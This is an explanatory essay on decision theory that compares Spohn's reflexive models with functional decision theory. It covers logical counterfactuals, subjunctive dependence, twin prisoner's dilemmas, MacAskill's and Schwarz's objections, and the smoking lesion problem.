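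Spohn therefore changes the rule for removing a decision node. The arrows he adds between the node's acts and its other effects always start at the acts, whatever their order in time. One of these arrows runs from act to prediction, and truncation leaves it in place. It indicates that the two share a cause no longer in the graph. Spohn argues that the causal structure is the same whether the prediction comes before or after the act, so timing shouldn't determine whether the connection survives.

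A causal decision theorist can object to this step. Spohn accepts Eells's condition that the agent is certain what decision situation she is in. Given that certainty, her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction in either Spohn's graph or Eells's. The act and the prediction become dependent again only after Spohn removes the decision node and her knowledge of it. He has a reason to remove them, since she uses the ordinary graph to reach her decision. But his argument then requires her to treat the decision as open while she weighs her options, even though it has already affected the predictor.

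Timing is a further difficulty for Spohn's account. In the toxin puzzle, the scientist asks for an early decision, but in Newcomb's problem the agent may not hear about the boxes until after the prediction, and a decision she makes then can't have caused it. Spohn replies that she may have been committed to taking one box all along, just by being rational, and that she discovers this when she deliberates. He compares this commitment to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which people hold for years without considering the question. He concedes that this reply may be the weak part of his account. Yudkowsky doesn't need an early decision, because a computation has the same output whenever anyone works it out. But his arrows from the computation, unlike Spohn's arrows from the decision, aren't causal in the ordinary sense.

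### A model that refers to itself

Spohn's reflexive model represents the agent's present decision situation, and one of its nodes has a value that represents the same situation. A model can't contain all of itself as a proper part, so Spohn takes that value to be the smaller, ordinary model left after reduction and truncation.

In functional decision theory, the self-reference is harder to avoid. The agent's procedure takes her model of the world as an input, and in Yudkowsky and Soares's formulation, she intervenes on the node for the procedure's output given that model. The model therefore contains a variable whose name refers to the model. If the name had to include the full model, writing it out would never end, because each copy of the model would contain the name, which would contain another copy of the model.

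A name can avoid this by giving instructions for constructing the model. Programmers call the technique quining, after the philosopher W. V. Quine, and use it to write programs that print their own text. It also works in English:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction prints the instruction itself. The quoted text is only about half of the instruction, and the other half explains how to complete it.

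Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938, shows that a program can use its own text in a computation. For any computable function f of two inputs, there is a program p that outputs f(p, x) on every input x. To construct p, let S(y) be the program that, given x, runs program y on the pair (y, x). Then let e be a program that, given a pair (y, x), computes f(S(y), x), and let p = S(e). Given x, p runs e on (e, x), which yields f(S(e), x) = f(p, x). So a program can be written to compute anything about itself that another program could compute from its text. In the same way, an agent can have a model that contains an accurate description of the model itself.

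The agent can start with the variable's name, without knowing its value. The inspector could label a node "678 × 987" before anybody had multiplied the numbers. Similarly, the agent can find the node labelled with her own procedure and its inputs, try out each possible value, and compare the results. Her final output is the node's value. Yudkowsky made this point in an earlier outline of his theory, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), where the formula defining the computation contains the words "this computation". This doesn't lead to an endless regress, because the formula assumes an output rather than running itself to get one.

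Representing the procedure as a node does not explain what it means for the node to have a different value. If the procedure outputs "one box" on these inputs, then its outputting "two boxes" is as impossible as 678 × 987 equaling 669168. The agent needs a logical counterfactual, a statement of what would be the case if the procedure did output "two boxes".

An agent can change which function she uses to make decisions, but asking what would happen if she did so doesn't avoid the question of what would be the case if her current function had an output it doesn't have. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an agent whose actual function, d, goes through a list of other functions, works out how well she would do with each, and copies the best. Suppose that one function on the list, f, takes one box. The predictor made a prediction about d, so if the agent imagines replacing d with f and changes nothing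 else, the prediction stays the same and f merely leaves $1,000 behind. To see any advantage in f, she has to imagine that everyone who predicted d made their predictions as if d behaved like f, which means imagining that d has an output it doesn't have.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that they need such counterfactuals but have no satisfactory account of them. They regard the problem as technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. They also point out that an agent needs to know only how things such as other people's predictions would differ if her own procedure had a different output, which people seem to judge reasonably well. This doesn't require a theory of all impossible suppositions.

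### Probabilities for one's own acts

Probabilities for the values of the decision-procedure node amount to probabilities for the agent's own act. Spohn argued in 1977 that a model of someone's deliberation shouldn't contain any such probabilities, and Isaac Levi later defended the same principle under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

As Spohn explains the principle, an agent forms an intention from her desires and her beliefs about the world, and can then predict that she will act on it. This prediction comes from the intention and plays no part in forming it, so a model of how she decides should leave it out. Instead of one probability distribution over all the variables, including her acts, the model has a separate distribution over the other variables for each act she might choose. The principle also implies that acts have no parents in the graph, because giving an act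 parents means specifying its probability given their values.

The cosmic ray problem, from Yudkowsky and Soares, shows how these probabilities can lead an agent to choose badly. An EDT agent can take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray strikes her brain and makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose she expects to take the $1 unless a ray strikes. Taking the $100 would then be evidence that one has struck, which would leave her $900 worse off overall, so she takes the $1. Unlike an EDT agent who is certain of her act, she can evaluate the alternative, but she still takes the smaller sum because she expected to.

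People do seem to have probabilities for their own acts, though. A driver knows that she will drive on the right tomorrow, and someone who plans to take the bus if it rains and walk otherwise should think she is as likely to take the bus as it is to rain. Spohn himself raises the case of plans, and asks why an agent who can predict other people's behaviour shouldn't be able to predict her own, when she has much more evidence about herself.

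His 2012 paper keeps a weaker form of the principle. The reflexive model assigns probabilities to everything, including the act the agent is now considering. The ordinary model he derives from it contains everything relevant to the choice but assigns no probabilities to that act. An agent may therefore predict what she will do, as long as she doesn't use the prediction to choose.

But a causal decision theorist sometimes has to use it. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the predictor has filled the closed box in 63 of 100 earlier games, and the player can press a third button to take both boxes and place a $100 bet that pays $500 if the closed box is full. A player who thinks the box has a 63% chance of being full values the bet at $315, presses the third button, and almost certainly loses the $100. To avoid this mistake, she has to realise before choosing that she will take both boxes, and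 so lower her probability that the closed box is full.

In other cases, an agent who predicts her own act has no stable choice. In Gibbard and Harper's example, a man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. He can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already predicted where he will be. Under CDT, he should flee if he expects to stay, and stay if he expects to flee. The philosopher James Joyce has such an agent adjust his probabilities until the options seem equally good. If survival is worth $1,000,000 and the journey costs $1,000, this happens when he gives a probability of 50.05% to staying. On Levi's principle, he couldn't begin this adjustment.

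An FDT agent can assign a probability to her own output, because the intervention removes the factor through which that probability would have affected how she compares her options. In the cosmic ray problem, she takes the $100 whatever she expected to do. In Newcomb's problem, she can be almost certain that she will take one box, and therefore that the closed box is full, without being tempted to take both. To evaluate taking both, she supposes that her procedure had that output, in which case the closed box is probably empty.

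### One diagram for agent and observer

An observer can also use Andy's network. If the observer thinks there is a 60% chance that Andy will take only the closed box, they should assign the same probability to the box being full, since Andy's copy determines what is in it. Andy should reason the same way if he makes a rough guess at his own choice beforehand. He and the observer can also agree on what would have happened if his procedure had produced the other output.

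Yudkowsky gives the example of Bob, a causal decision theorist who watches a thousand games of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is always right. When Bob sees a player take one box, he infers that it contains the million. His network supports this inference because the player's predisposition affects both the choice and the contents of the box. When Bob's own turn comes, he evaluates his options by cutting the arrows into his act, so he treats the contents of the box as independent of what he does. He has replaced a network that was right a thousand times with one that differs only in treating him as an exception. Yudkowsky asks why a causal network that is supposed to represent reality should change when Bob sits down to play.

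Yudkowsky adds that Bob imagines something he can see is impossible. If the predictor runs an exact copy of Bob, Bob is imagining that one computation has two different outputs. A TDT agent also imagines impossible things, since her procedure has only one output and she considers several. But she doesn't yet know which of them are impossible. Even if she can guess what she will decide, she doesn't know it as a logical fact as long as further thought might change her mind.

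Bob can accept much of this and still take both boxes. He can cut the arrows to evaluate an act without believing that he will outwit the predictor. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the man in Damascus knows that Death will find him in either city. Yudkowsky says that people can use his diagrams for their probabilities without adopting his decision rule. So the comparison with the observer gives Bob a reason to include the decision-procedure node in his network, but he needs a further reason to set that node when he chooses.

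Yudkowsky suggests that Bob try taking one box, just once, out of curiosity. Bob's calculation implied that he would get nothing, but he would find a million dollars. A causal decision theorist would instead propose waiting until Bob is about to take both boxes, then having an outside force that the predictor didn't know about press the one-box button for him. Bob would then get nothing, as he calculated. Each side can expect its own experiment to succeed, because Yudkowsky's changes the outcome of Bob's reasoning, while the other changes only which button is pressed.

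## Copies, predictors and similar agents

The outcome of Bob's reasoning affects the closed box only because the predictor has already gone through the same reasoning. An agent who sets her decision-procedure node therefore has to know which other nodes to connect to it. This is easiest for exact copies. Most predictors, and most other people, are at best rough copies of the agent, and the rules for connecting them are less certain.

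### Two instances, one node

Heat makes human brains slightly random. In Yudkowsky's copied player, Andy, a pseudo-random program supplies the noise instead. It produces the same numbers every time it starts from the same point, so a second run of Andy goes exactly like the first. Andy and his copy both hear a recorded statement that the experimenters have already filled the closed box or left it empty. This is true for Andy and false for the copy, but neither can tell which one he is.

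The network for the experiment has these arrows:

Andy at seven → Andy at eight → Payoff

Andy at seven → Copy → Closed box → Payoff

Output of Andy's procedure → Andy at eight

Output of Andy's procedure → Copy

Each of the two choices has two parents, Andy's state at seven and the output node. Andy's state determines which computation he and the copy will carry out, and the output node represents the result of that computation.

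As with the calculators, the common origin of Andy and the copy doesn't screen off one choice from the other. A causal decision theorist who saw the copy take one box would expect Andy to do the same, and would attribute the match to their common origin. That explanation fails if she already knows everything about the origin, a difficulty Yudkowsky had not seen anyone raise.

A common origin isn't enough to justify a shared node, since two calculators from one factory give unrelated answers if they do different sums. It isn't necessary either. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two working calculators on opposite sides of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. Both will show 7336 for 6288 + 1048.

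Yudkowsky also gives an example from medicine. Suppose researchers assign patients to groups with a pseudo-random program, and an earlier trial of another drug used the same program, with the same starting number, on the same patients. Both trials would then have the same treatment group, so the researchers couldn't tell the effects of the two drugs apart.

### Predictors that take shortcuts

A predictor can get the answer to a computation without repeating its steps. Yudkowsky recalls the story of the young Carl Friedrich Gauss, whose teacher told him to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss saw at once that the answer was 5050. The numbers form 50 pairs, such as 1 and 100 or 2 and 99, that each add up to 101. His shortcut had to give the same answer as the long calculation, although the two shared almost no steps.

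Yudkowsky's first rule covers shortcuts of this kind. If the reasoner can prove that the predictor's computation gives the same answer as Andy's, both computations get the same node, just as 987 × 678 and 678 × 987 did. The predictor might, for example, leave out parts of Andy's program that provably make no difference to his choice.

Yudkowsky also applies it, more loosely, to people who ask the same question about themselves. Mary works out whether chewing gum would be best for Mary, and Norman works out whether it would be best for Norman, but the questions are the same if both names are replaced with "I". He suggests that if Mary and Norman evaluate their options exactly enough, one could perhaps prove that they will reach the same conclusion.

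Ordinary predictions can rarely be proved. Suppose the real Andy is in a room with green walls, and the predictor runs a million versions of him in rooms of every colour except green. If 999 in 1,000 of them take one box, the predictor has good reason to be 99.9% confident that the real Andy will do the same. Strictly speaking, versions in rooms of different colours carry out different computations, because wall colour is one of the inputs. But wall colour gives nobody a reason to take one box or two. An Andy in a red room might feel that he should take the colour into account, but still reason exactly as he would in a blue room.

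This no longer holds if Andy knows that the real game takes place in the green room, since the colour would then affect what he has reason to do. It also fails if he is so evenly balanced between the options that any small disturbance could change his choice. In that case, the predictor might find 70% of the versions choosing one way and 30% the other. Yudkowsky doubts that many people with views on Newcomb's problem are so evenly balanced. A philosopher who argues that tiny disturbances would make Andy unpredictable probably has opinions firm enough to make their own choice easy to predict.

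For imperfect predictors, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's decision-procedure node to an ordinary node for the prediction, with a conditional probability such as

P(prediction is one box | output is one box) = 0.999.

Two separate nodes with no arrow between them would make the prediction and the choice independent. If the predictor is equally accurate about both outputs, taking one box is worth $999,000 and taking both is worth $2,000. Yudkowsky doesn't think small chances of error change his theory's advice in any of the cases he considers.

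He gives two reasons for pointing the arrow from Andy to the prediction. First, if someone changed a setting in Andy's program, the predictor would change her simulation to match, but changing her simulation would not affect Andy. Second, which approximation she uses is a fact about the world that one could discover, like the make of a calculator. Her own program would need a computation node only if it had several instances that mattered, for example if two predictors used the same flawed program and so made the same mistakes.

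Yudkowsky compares such predictions to the Miller–Rabin primality test. A number that isn't prime passes one round of the test with a probability of at most 1/4, so it passes ten independent rounds less than once in a million times. Mathematicians therefore already use probabilities to reason about fixed facts. But the test's error rate follows from a theorem, while the 99.9% for Andy is an extrapolation from rooms of other colours. Yudkowsky calls his reasoning about the arrow "somewhat ad-hoc" and says that people should abandon it if it ever leads them to take a plainly improbable world seriously.

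### Subjunctive dependence

These rules are meant to capture what Yudkowsky and Soares call *subjunctive dependence*. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of each subjunctively depends on that function, so both would behave differently if the function had a different output. Two calculators adding 6288 and 1048 are related in this way, even if neither affects the other.

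They contrast subjunctive dependence with coincidental correlation. Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. Someone who knows only that the colours match can look at one calculator and infer the colour of the other. But if the owner in Paris had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. The colours are therefore correlated without subjunctive dependence.

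Ordinary causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. A scribe in Paris writes down whatever number a calculator there shows. If it had shown a different number, she would have written that instead, so her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively.

FDT uses subjunctive dependence the way CDT uses causal dependence. An FDT agent imagines changing the output of her decision procedure and everything that subjunctively depends on it, while holding the rest of the world fixed. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has modelled how the agent decides, so the prediction changes in the imagined world. Cheryl's migraine stays the same, because how she decides whether to eat a banana plays no part in producing it.

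Yudkowsky and Soares write that one could equally well describe the two calculators as depending on each other. They say they mention the function only because it makes the theory easier to explain, and they don't claim that functions exist separately from the machines that compute them.

Their definition covers systems that compute the same function, but defenders of the theory apply the idea more widely. Levinstein and Soares (2020) write in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that if a predictor runs a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent, its output should still vary with hers. They also consider a version of the Damascus story in which Death knows nothing about how people think and uses an appointment book to look up where they will be. If the agent believes the book is reliable, they argue, she should treat the entry as dependent on her procedure.

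Suppose 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor goes by eye colour alone. A blue-eyed agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) should see no dependence between her decision procedure and the prediction, so she should take both boxes.

A predictor who expects all blue-eyed people to take both boxes will be right about 99% of them, so reliability alone can't distinguish the two cases. They seem to differ in that the book would have contained a different entry if the agent had been going to choose differently, while her eyes would still have been blue. This is plausible, but it relies on the same counterfactual judgement that the arrow is supposed to represent.

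The eye-colour case also depends on how the other blue-eyed people make their choices. If most of them followed the agent's own procedure, a different output would have changed their choices and therefore the statistics the predictor relies on, so her prediction would depend on the procedure. To draw the graph, the agent has to know both what evidence the predictor has and how that evidence was produced.

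### The prisoner's dilemma against a possible twin

Yudkowsky and Soares use a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin, who is in a separate room and reasons exactly as she does. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent defects, because defecting earns her an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does. An FDT agent sets the output of a procedure that both players follow, so she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and cooperates. David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this problem has the same structure as Newcomb's, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction.

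Other players are seldom guaranteed to be twins. To see how much certainty an agent needs, take a version with smaller payoffs:

| Agent's payoff | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

The agent assigns probability s to the other player following her procedure. If he doesn't, he cooperates with a fixed probability c, whatever her procedure outputs. The network can represent her uncertainty with a gating variable, a node whose value determines which of several computations a person or machine carries out. Yudkowsky proposes one for a predictor whose program may or may not be equivalent to Andy's. In this game, the gating variable determines whether the other player uses the agent's procedure or chooses another way. No arrow runs from her decision-procedure node to the gating variable, so s stays the same when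 she compares her options.

If her procedure outputs "cooperate", a player who follows it also cooperates, and she gets 2. If it outputs "defect", he defects too, and she gets 1. Adding the case in which he follows some other procedure gives

EU(cooperate) = s × 2 + (1 − s) × [c × 2 + (1 − c) × 0] = 2s + 2c(1 − s)

EU(defect) = s × 1 + (1 − s) × [c × 3 + (1 − c) × 1] = s + (1 − s)(1 + 2c).

Subtracting the second from the first, the terms with c cancel:

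EU(cooperate) − EU(defect) = s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1.

Cooperating is therefore better exactly when s is greater than 1/2. The value of c doesn't affect this comparison because defecting against a player who isn't a twin always gains exactly 1, either 3 instead of 2 or 1 instead of 0. If s is 0.6 and c is 0.9, cooperating is worth 1.92 and defecting 1.72. If c falls to 0.1, both are worth less, 1.28 and 1.08, but the difference is still 0.2.

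For a CDT agent, defecting comes out ahead by 1 even if s is 1.

The threshold of 1/2 comes from these payoffs. With Yudkowsky and Soares's dollar amounts, mutual cooperation is worth $999,000 more than mutual defection, while defecting against someone who isn't a twin gains $1,000. An agent should then cooperate if s is above 0.1%. This matches the earlier result for Newcomb's problem, where any accuracy above 50.05% favours taking one box, because a player who follows the agent's procedure 0.1% of the time and otherwise tosses a fair coin makes the same move as the agent 50.05% of the time.

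The probability s differs from the probability that the two players make the same move. Two strangers who both defect, each for their own reasons, make the same move, but neither would gain by cooperating. The right move also depends on what an agent means by calling another player "60% similar". If there is a 60% chance that he follows her exact procedure, she should cooperate. If he is instead an imperfect copy who makes the same move as she does with probability m, whichever move her procedure outputs, then cooperating is worth 2m and defecting is worth m + 3(1 − m). She should then cooperate only if m is greater than 3/4, so at 60% she should defect.

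The calculation also assumes that a player who isn't the agent's twin doesn't respond to what the agent would do. That assumption would be wrong for a program that reads the agent's source code before it chooses.

The same reasoning applies to larger groups. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ten people who can each pay $1,000 to vote, and who each receive $1,000,000 if all ten do. If everyone knows that the whole group follows CDT, nobody votes unless they already expected the other nine to. Members of a group that follows FDT see that their decisions aren't independent, so they all vote. Yudkowsky and Soares expect problems like these to arise often between AI systems, because programs are easier to copy and predict than people.

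### Predictors that use no copy

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), William MacAskill objects that most ways of predicting a choice don't involve running the agent's procedure or anything like it. A predictor might look at how the agent has behaved before, or ask only where the agent comes from, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. On the most natural reading, FDT treats such links as mere correlations and recommends taking both boxes. But MacAskill argues that the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

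Defenders can accept two-boxing in the nationality case, as Levinstein and Soares do for eye colour. Scots find a full box whatever they choose, so Scots who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. If a Scot knows her nationality and knows that the predictor uses nothing else, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, so an EDT agent would also take both boxes.

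An agent who doesn't know how the predictor works can use a gating variable again. Let s be the probability that the prediction comes from an accurate model of her reasoning, and suppose that otherwise the opaque box is full with some fixed probability. With Newcomb's payoffs, she should take one box if s is above 0.1%. FDT therefore recommends taking one box in many cases where the agent is unsure that someone has modelled her.

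Past behaviour is harder to classify. Whether it belongs on the node depends on how similar the earlier decisions were to the current one, and the theory doesn't provide a measure of similarity. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a woman who wants to get fit but would rather skip the gym on any given day. They argue that if nothing relevant changes from week to week, she should expect to make the same choice in future that she makes today. By the same reasoning, a predictor who has watched an agent choose between boxes many times has seen the results of nearly the same computation, while a predictor who knows only what the agent usually orders for lunch has not.

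MacAskill bases a second objection on this gap. Suppose a physical condition makes people more likely to take one box and also mechanically causes money to be put in the closed box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. In a second case, another agent looks for the condition and fills the box when she finds it. MacAskill assumes that FDT would now recommend taking one box. He then imagines a series of cases between these two, in which the second agent understands less and less of what she is doing. FDT's recommendation has to switch somewhere in the series, even though neighbouring cases hardly differ.

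A sudden switch isn't a problem in itself, because any theory that maximises expected utility has such switches. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the best move changes when s passes 1/2, but the difference in expected utility between the moves shrinks smoothly to zero as s approaches that point. MacAskill's series is more troublesome because the second agent can be equally reliable throughout. Her prediction counts as depending on the procedure in some cases and not in others, and the definition doesn't allow for degrees of dependence.

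Defenders might reply that checking for a physical condition is like checking eye colour, and recommend taking both boxes throughout the series. But a brain scan also reveals a physical condition that affects how someone chooses, and the more detailed the scan, the closer an accurate reading of it comes to working out what the person's procedure will output. So there is still a range of cases between eye colour and a full simulation, and the theory doesn't specify where in that range dependence begins. An agent could assign each link a probability of being a real dependence, which would make the change gradual, but she would still need some idea of what counts as a real dependence.

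### Which function a machine computes

It can be unclear whether two machines run the same algorithm, even when they look nearly identical. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary calculator would not, so for 6288 + 1048 it shows −7336. It might compute the sum and then reverse the sign, in which case it runs a different algorithm. Or a minus sign might mean "positive" in the country where it was made, in which case it runs the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill thinks no further fact determines which description is correct. If he is right, there may be no fact about whether the predictor has run the agent's procedure, even if she has simulated the agent in full.

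Yudkowsky's first rule handles the minus signs quite well. The ordinary calculator shows 7336 if and only if the foreign one shows −7336. Someone who knows how both machines work can therefore use one node for both, whatever the minus sign means, and add a rule for turning the answer into marks on each screen. Similarly, a simulated Andy could signal "one box" by turning on a red light. The predictor would need to know the code, but not whether the light really meant one box.

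But MacAskill's objection is about more than notation. Most accounts of physical computation match an object's states with an algorithm's steps, and they usually allow many matchings for the same object. Some part of the American economy might happen to match the agent's decision procedure. An FDT agent who imagined a different output would then have to imagine a different economy too, and might choose based on that irrelevant change.

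One reply is that a network describes the agent's beliefs, so it doesn't need a fact about what every object "really" computes. This fits Yudkowsky's account of computation nodes as a way of organising uncertainty. On this view, the question is whether the agent can infer one output from the other before she knows either. She can do this for Andy and his copy. But if she could match the economy with a decision procedure only after working out what both would do, she couldn't use the match to predict anything.

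This excludes artificial matchings, but two sensible people with the same evidence could draw different networks and therefore make different choices, with nothing to show which of them was wrong. Prior probabilities already allow some disagreement of this kind, and the choice of links would add to it. Usefulness for prediction is also too weak a test. It would count the two pink calculators as linked, along with Cheryl's bananas and the migraines that a colleague can predict from them, although subjunctive dependence is supposed to leave out such correlations.

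Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), raises a related problem. When an agent imagines FDT giving a different output in one decision problem, may she hold its output in a second problem fixed? If not, she could end up choosing an act because of the advantages of a different act in the second problem. But if she always holds other outputs fixed, an Andy in a green room would have to imagine his own choice changing while the Andys in blue rooms chose as before, so the predictor's evidence would no longer vary with his choice. FDT therefore needs some outputs to change together and others to stay fixed.

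Schwarz's own example is a man deciding whether to have children. He is sure that they would make him miserable, but he values existing, even miserably. He has reason to believe that his father followed FDT and faced exactly the same choice. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might well never have been born. Schwarz concludes that FDT tells him to have children and be miserable.

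For Levinstein and Soares, the inputs to a procedure include the agent's beliefs, desires and observations. A father who wanted children more than his son does, or expected to enjoy having them, would have had different inputs, so his choice might not vary with the son's. This helps FDT with most real fathers, but in Schwarz's example the father faced exactly the same choice. It is also unclear how different the father would have to be before the son could ignore him. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that FDT needs a theory of similarity between algorithms and that nobody has a complete one, but they think the right links are clear in the problems they discuss.

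Yudkowsky's reason for the direction of his arrow suggests a more practical test, which is to change a setting in the agent's program and see what else changes. If an engineer makes the change before the predictor copies the agent, the copy changes too, but the American economy and the colour of the Tokyo calculator don't. She could run this test without deciding what any machine really computes. But a program with a different setting runs a different computation, and the agent wants to know what would follow if her present computation had a different output. The result also depends on when the engineer makes the change. If she changes Andy's program at half past seven, after the predictor has copied him, neither the copy nor the box changes.

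## Not knowing which instance or which procedure one is

Andy can choose between the boxes without knowing whether he is the original or the copy. Both run the same procedure, so when he sets its output he sets it for both. But an agent can also be unsure which procedure she runs, for example if she may carry a gene that changes what she wants and can't tell by introspection whether she has it. A gating variable can represent this uncertainty. Uncertainty about the instance needs no extra node, but it raises the question of how to count the consequences of a choice that several instances make at once.

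### A lesion that selects the procedure

In the smoking lesion problem, which Brian Skyrms published in 1980, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer. Smoking doesn't cause the cancer, and 1% of people without the lesion also get it. Yudkowsky and Soares value smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000. If smoking is a sure sign of the lesion, the evidential calculation is the same as in Newcomb's problem. Refraining is worth $990,000 and smoking $11,000, so an EDT agent refrains. A CDT agent smokes, because smoking doesn't affect the lesion.

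An FDT agent can't relabel her network in the same way. Cancer doesn't depend on how she decides, so it gets no arrow from her procedure. But the lesion affects what she wants, and so which computation her brain carries out. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that with the lesion she values smoking at $1,000, and without it at −$1. Applying one decision rule to two sets of preferences gives two computations. Call them S, for the preferences of someone with the lesion, and R, for those of someone without it. The arrows are

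Lesion → Cancer

Lesion → Act

Output of S → Act

Output of R → Act

and the act equals the output of S if the lesion is present and the output of R if it is absent. The lesion is therefore a gating variable. When it is present, the act doesn't depend on R at all, which Yudkowsky calls a context-specific independence. No arrow runs from the lesion to either output. What S outputs is as fixed as the product of 678 and 987, and the lesion only settles whether this particular brain carries out S.

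Suppose the agent does have the lesion but can't tell. Her brain is carrying out S, so she sets the output of S. Let p be her probability of having the lesion, and q her probability that R outputs "smoke". Then

EU(smoke) = p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

EU(refrain) = p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000).

The $10,000 is the expected value of a 1% chance of keeping $1,000,000, and the $990,000 is the expected value of a 99% chance. Setting S leaves p unchanged. If she has no lesion, R determines what she does, so the terms with (1 − p) are the same in both lines. The expected value of smoking is therefore higher by p × $1,000, or $200 if p is 0.2, so she smokes.

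Yudkowsky had earlier used a version about chewing gum, because everyone knows that real smoking does cause cancer. A gene called CGTA makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, which protects against abscesses. The death rates are:

| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

An earlier study, made before anyone knew of the gene, found that 90% of chewers and 10% of other people died of abscesses before they were 50. (These figures can't be exact, since no mixture of 89% and 8% comes to 90%.)

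To explain the correlation, Yudkowsky supposes that people without the gene follow an evidential procedure, E, and avoid gum, while people with it follow a different procedure, X, and chew. An evidential reasoner who doesn't know his genes compares an 89% death rate for chewers with 11% for everyone else, and avoids gum. In the network, changing the output of X to "don't chew" would raise the death rate among carriers from 89% to 99% without changing anyone's genes. Nobody would then chew gum, so avoiding it would no longer indicate that someone lacks the gene. The evidential reasoner overlooks this. If he is a carrier, he is imagining that X has one output for him and another for every other carrier.

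Yudkowsky suggests a test in which the abscesses are merely uncomfortable and there is a new chance of getting one each day. If an evidential reasoner without the gene chewed gum for a few months, he would get fewer abscesses than before, although he had calculated that he would get far more.

### The tickle defence and other complaints

It is hard to see how the statistics in these problems could arise. Yudkowsky points out that in a population of causal decision theorists, everyone would start chewing gum as soon as the research came out, and chewing would stop being evidence of the gene. If only some people had read the research, the correlation would still vanish among those who had. He invents the procedures E and X to preserve the correlation.

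Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar complaint about the smoking lesion problem on behalf of EDT. If an EDT agent lives among other EDT agents, none of them smoke, so smoking can't be correlated with the lesion and her probabilities are false. For her probabilities to be true, the people around her must decide in some other way without her knowing it. She must also be ignorant of her own desires, an assumption Ellery Eells had already criticised as unrealistic. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it.

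The tickle defence, which would let Cheryl eat her banana, also lets an EDT agent smoke if the lesion works through a desire she can notice. In FDT's network, the desire is evidence about the gating variable. An agent who becomes certain she has the lesion sets p to 1, and smoking is then better by $1,000 under all three theories.

This reply doesn't cover the version with S and R, where the agent acts on her preferences but can't inspect them. That version is odd, though, because her calculation has to lead to the act without her seeing the answer. If she works out that smoking has the higher expected utility and notices the result, she learns that she is running S and has the lesion. *Operationalizing FDT*, an online essay on how to put the theory into practice, takes no position on whether an EDT agent would smoke, because that may depend on which part of her algorithm she identifies with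 and whether she knows what that algorithm is. The problem is therefore weak evidence against EDT, but its network is a clear example of how to represent doubt about one's own procedure.

### Being the predictor's simulation

If a predictor runs a full simulation of the agent, uncertainty about which instance she is can give even a causal decision theorist a reason to take one box. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is among those who have suggested this. Suppose Andy thinks it equally likely that he is the original or the copy, and that either of them would want the original to end up with as much money as possible. If he is the copy, taking one box causes the experimenters to fill the closed box, which gains the original $1,000,000. If he is the original, taking one box forgoes $1,000. On average, one box is better by

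0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500,

whatever he expects the other instance to do. All the effects are ordinary causal ones, and the argument works as long as Andy's probability of being the copy is above about 0.1%.

If Andy is selfish, not knowing whether he is the original or the copy no longer leads him to take one box under CDT. Suppose the experimenters delete the copy as soon as it has chosen, and each instance wants money only for itself. Andy gets nothing if he is the copy, whatever he does, and gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes if he is the original. If he is equally likely to be either, taking both boxes gets him $500 more on average, so a CDT agent takes both. A selfish Andy who sets the output of his decision procedure still takes one box, because he compares a 50% chance of $1,000,000 with a 50% chance of $1,000. A decision theory is supposed to work for selfish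 agents too, so saying that the copy ought to care about the original only criticizes Andy's preferences.

In the prisoner's dilemma between twins, too, a selfish twin who doesn't know which of the two she is can still see that defecting gains her $1,000 either way. She may also know which twin she is, because she has a blue hat and her twin has a red one. If the hats don't affect how the twins reason, their choices will still match, but she has no uncertainty about her identity that CDT could take into account.

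A predictor can also be accurate without creating anyone the agent might be, by finding a shortcut as Gauss did when he summed the numbers from 1 to 100. CDT would then recommend taking two boxes against this predictor and one box against an equally accurate predictor who ran a simulation. A causal decision theorist can accept that, since she never thought accuracy alone was a reason to take one box. She can conclude that the argument shows only that some versions of Newcomb's problem are not counterexamples to CDT. But the argument doesn't give people who find one-boxing obvious the justification they wanted, because few of them were moved by the thought that they might be simulations.

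### Best of three

Even when all the instances want the same thing, CDT can miss a large and certain gain. In a problem from *Operationalizing FDT*, someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances. Each instance can press a green button or do nothing. The agent gets $1,000 if at least two instances press, but loses $1 for each one that does, so she ends up with $997 if all three press.

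A CDT agent considers changing her own press while the other two instances stay as they are. If the others press, they secure the $1,000 without her, and her press only costs $1. If they don't, her press alone isn't enough and still costs $1. Pressing would help only if exactly one of the others pressed, and two identical deterministic instances can't differ. So she doesn't press, whichever of the three she thinks she is, and gets nothing. An FDT agent sets the output that all three share, compares $997 for pressing with $0 for not pressing, and presses.

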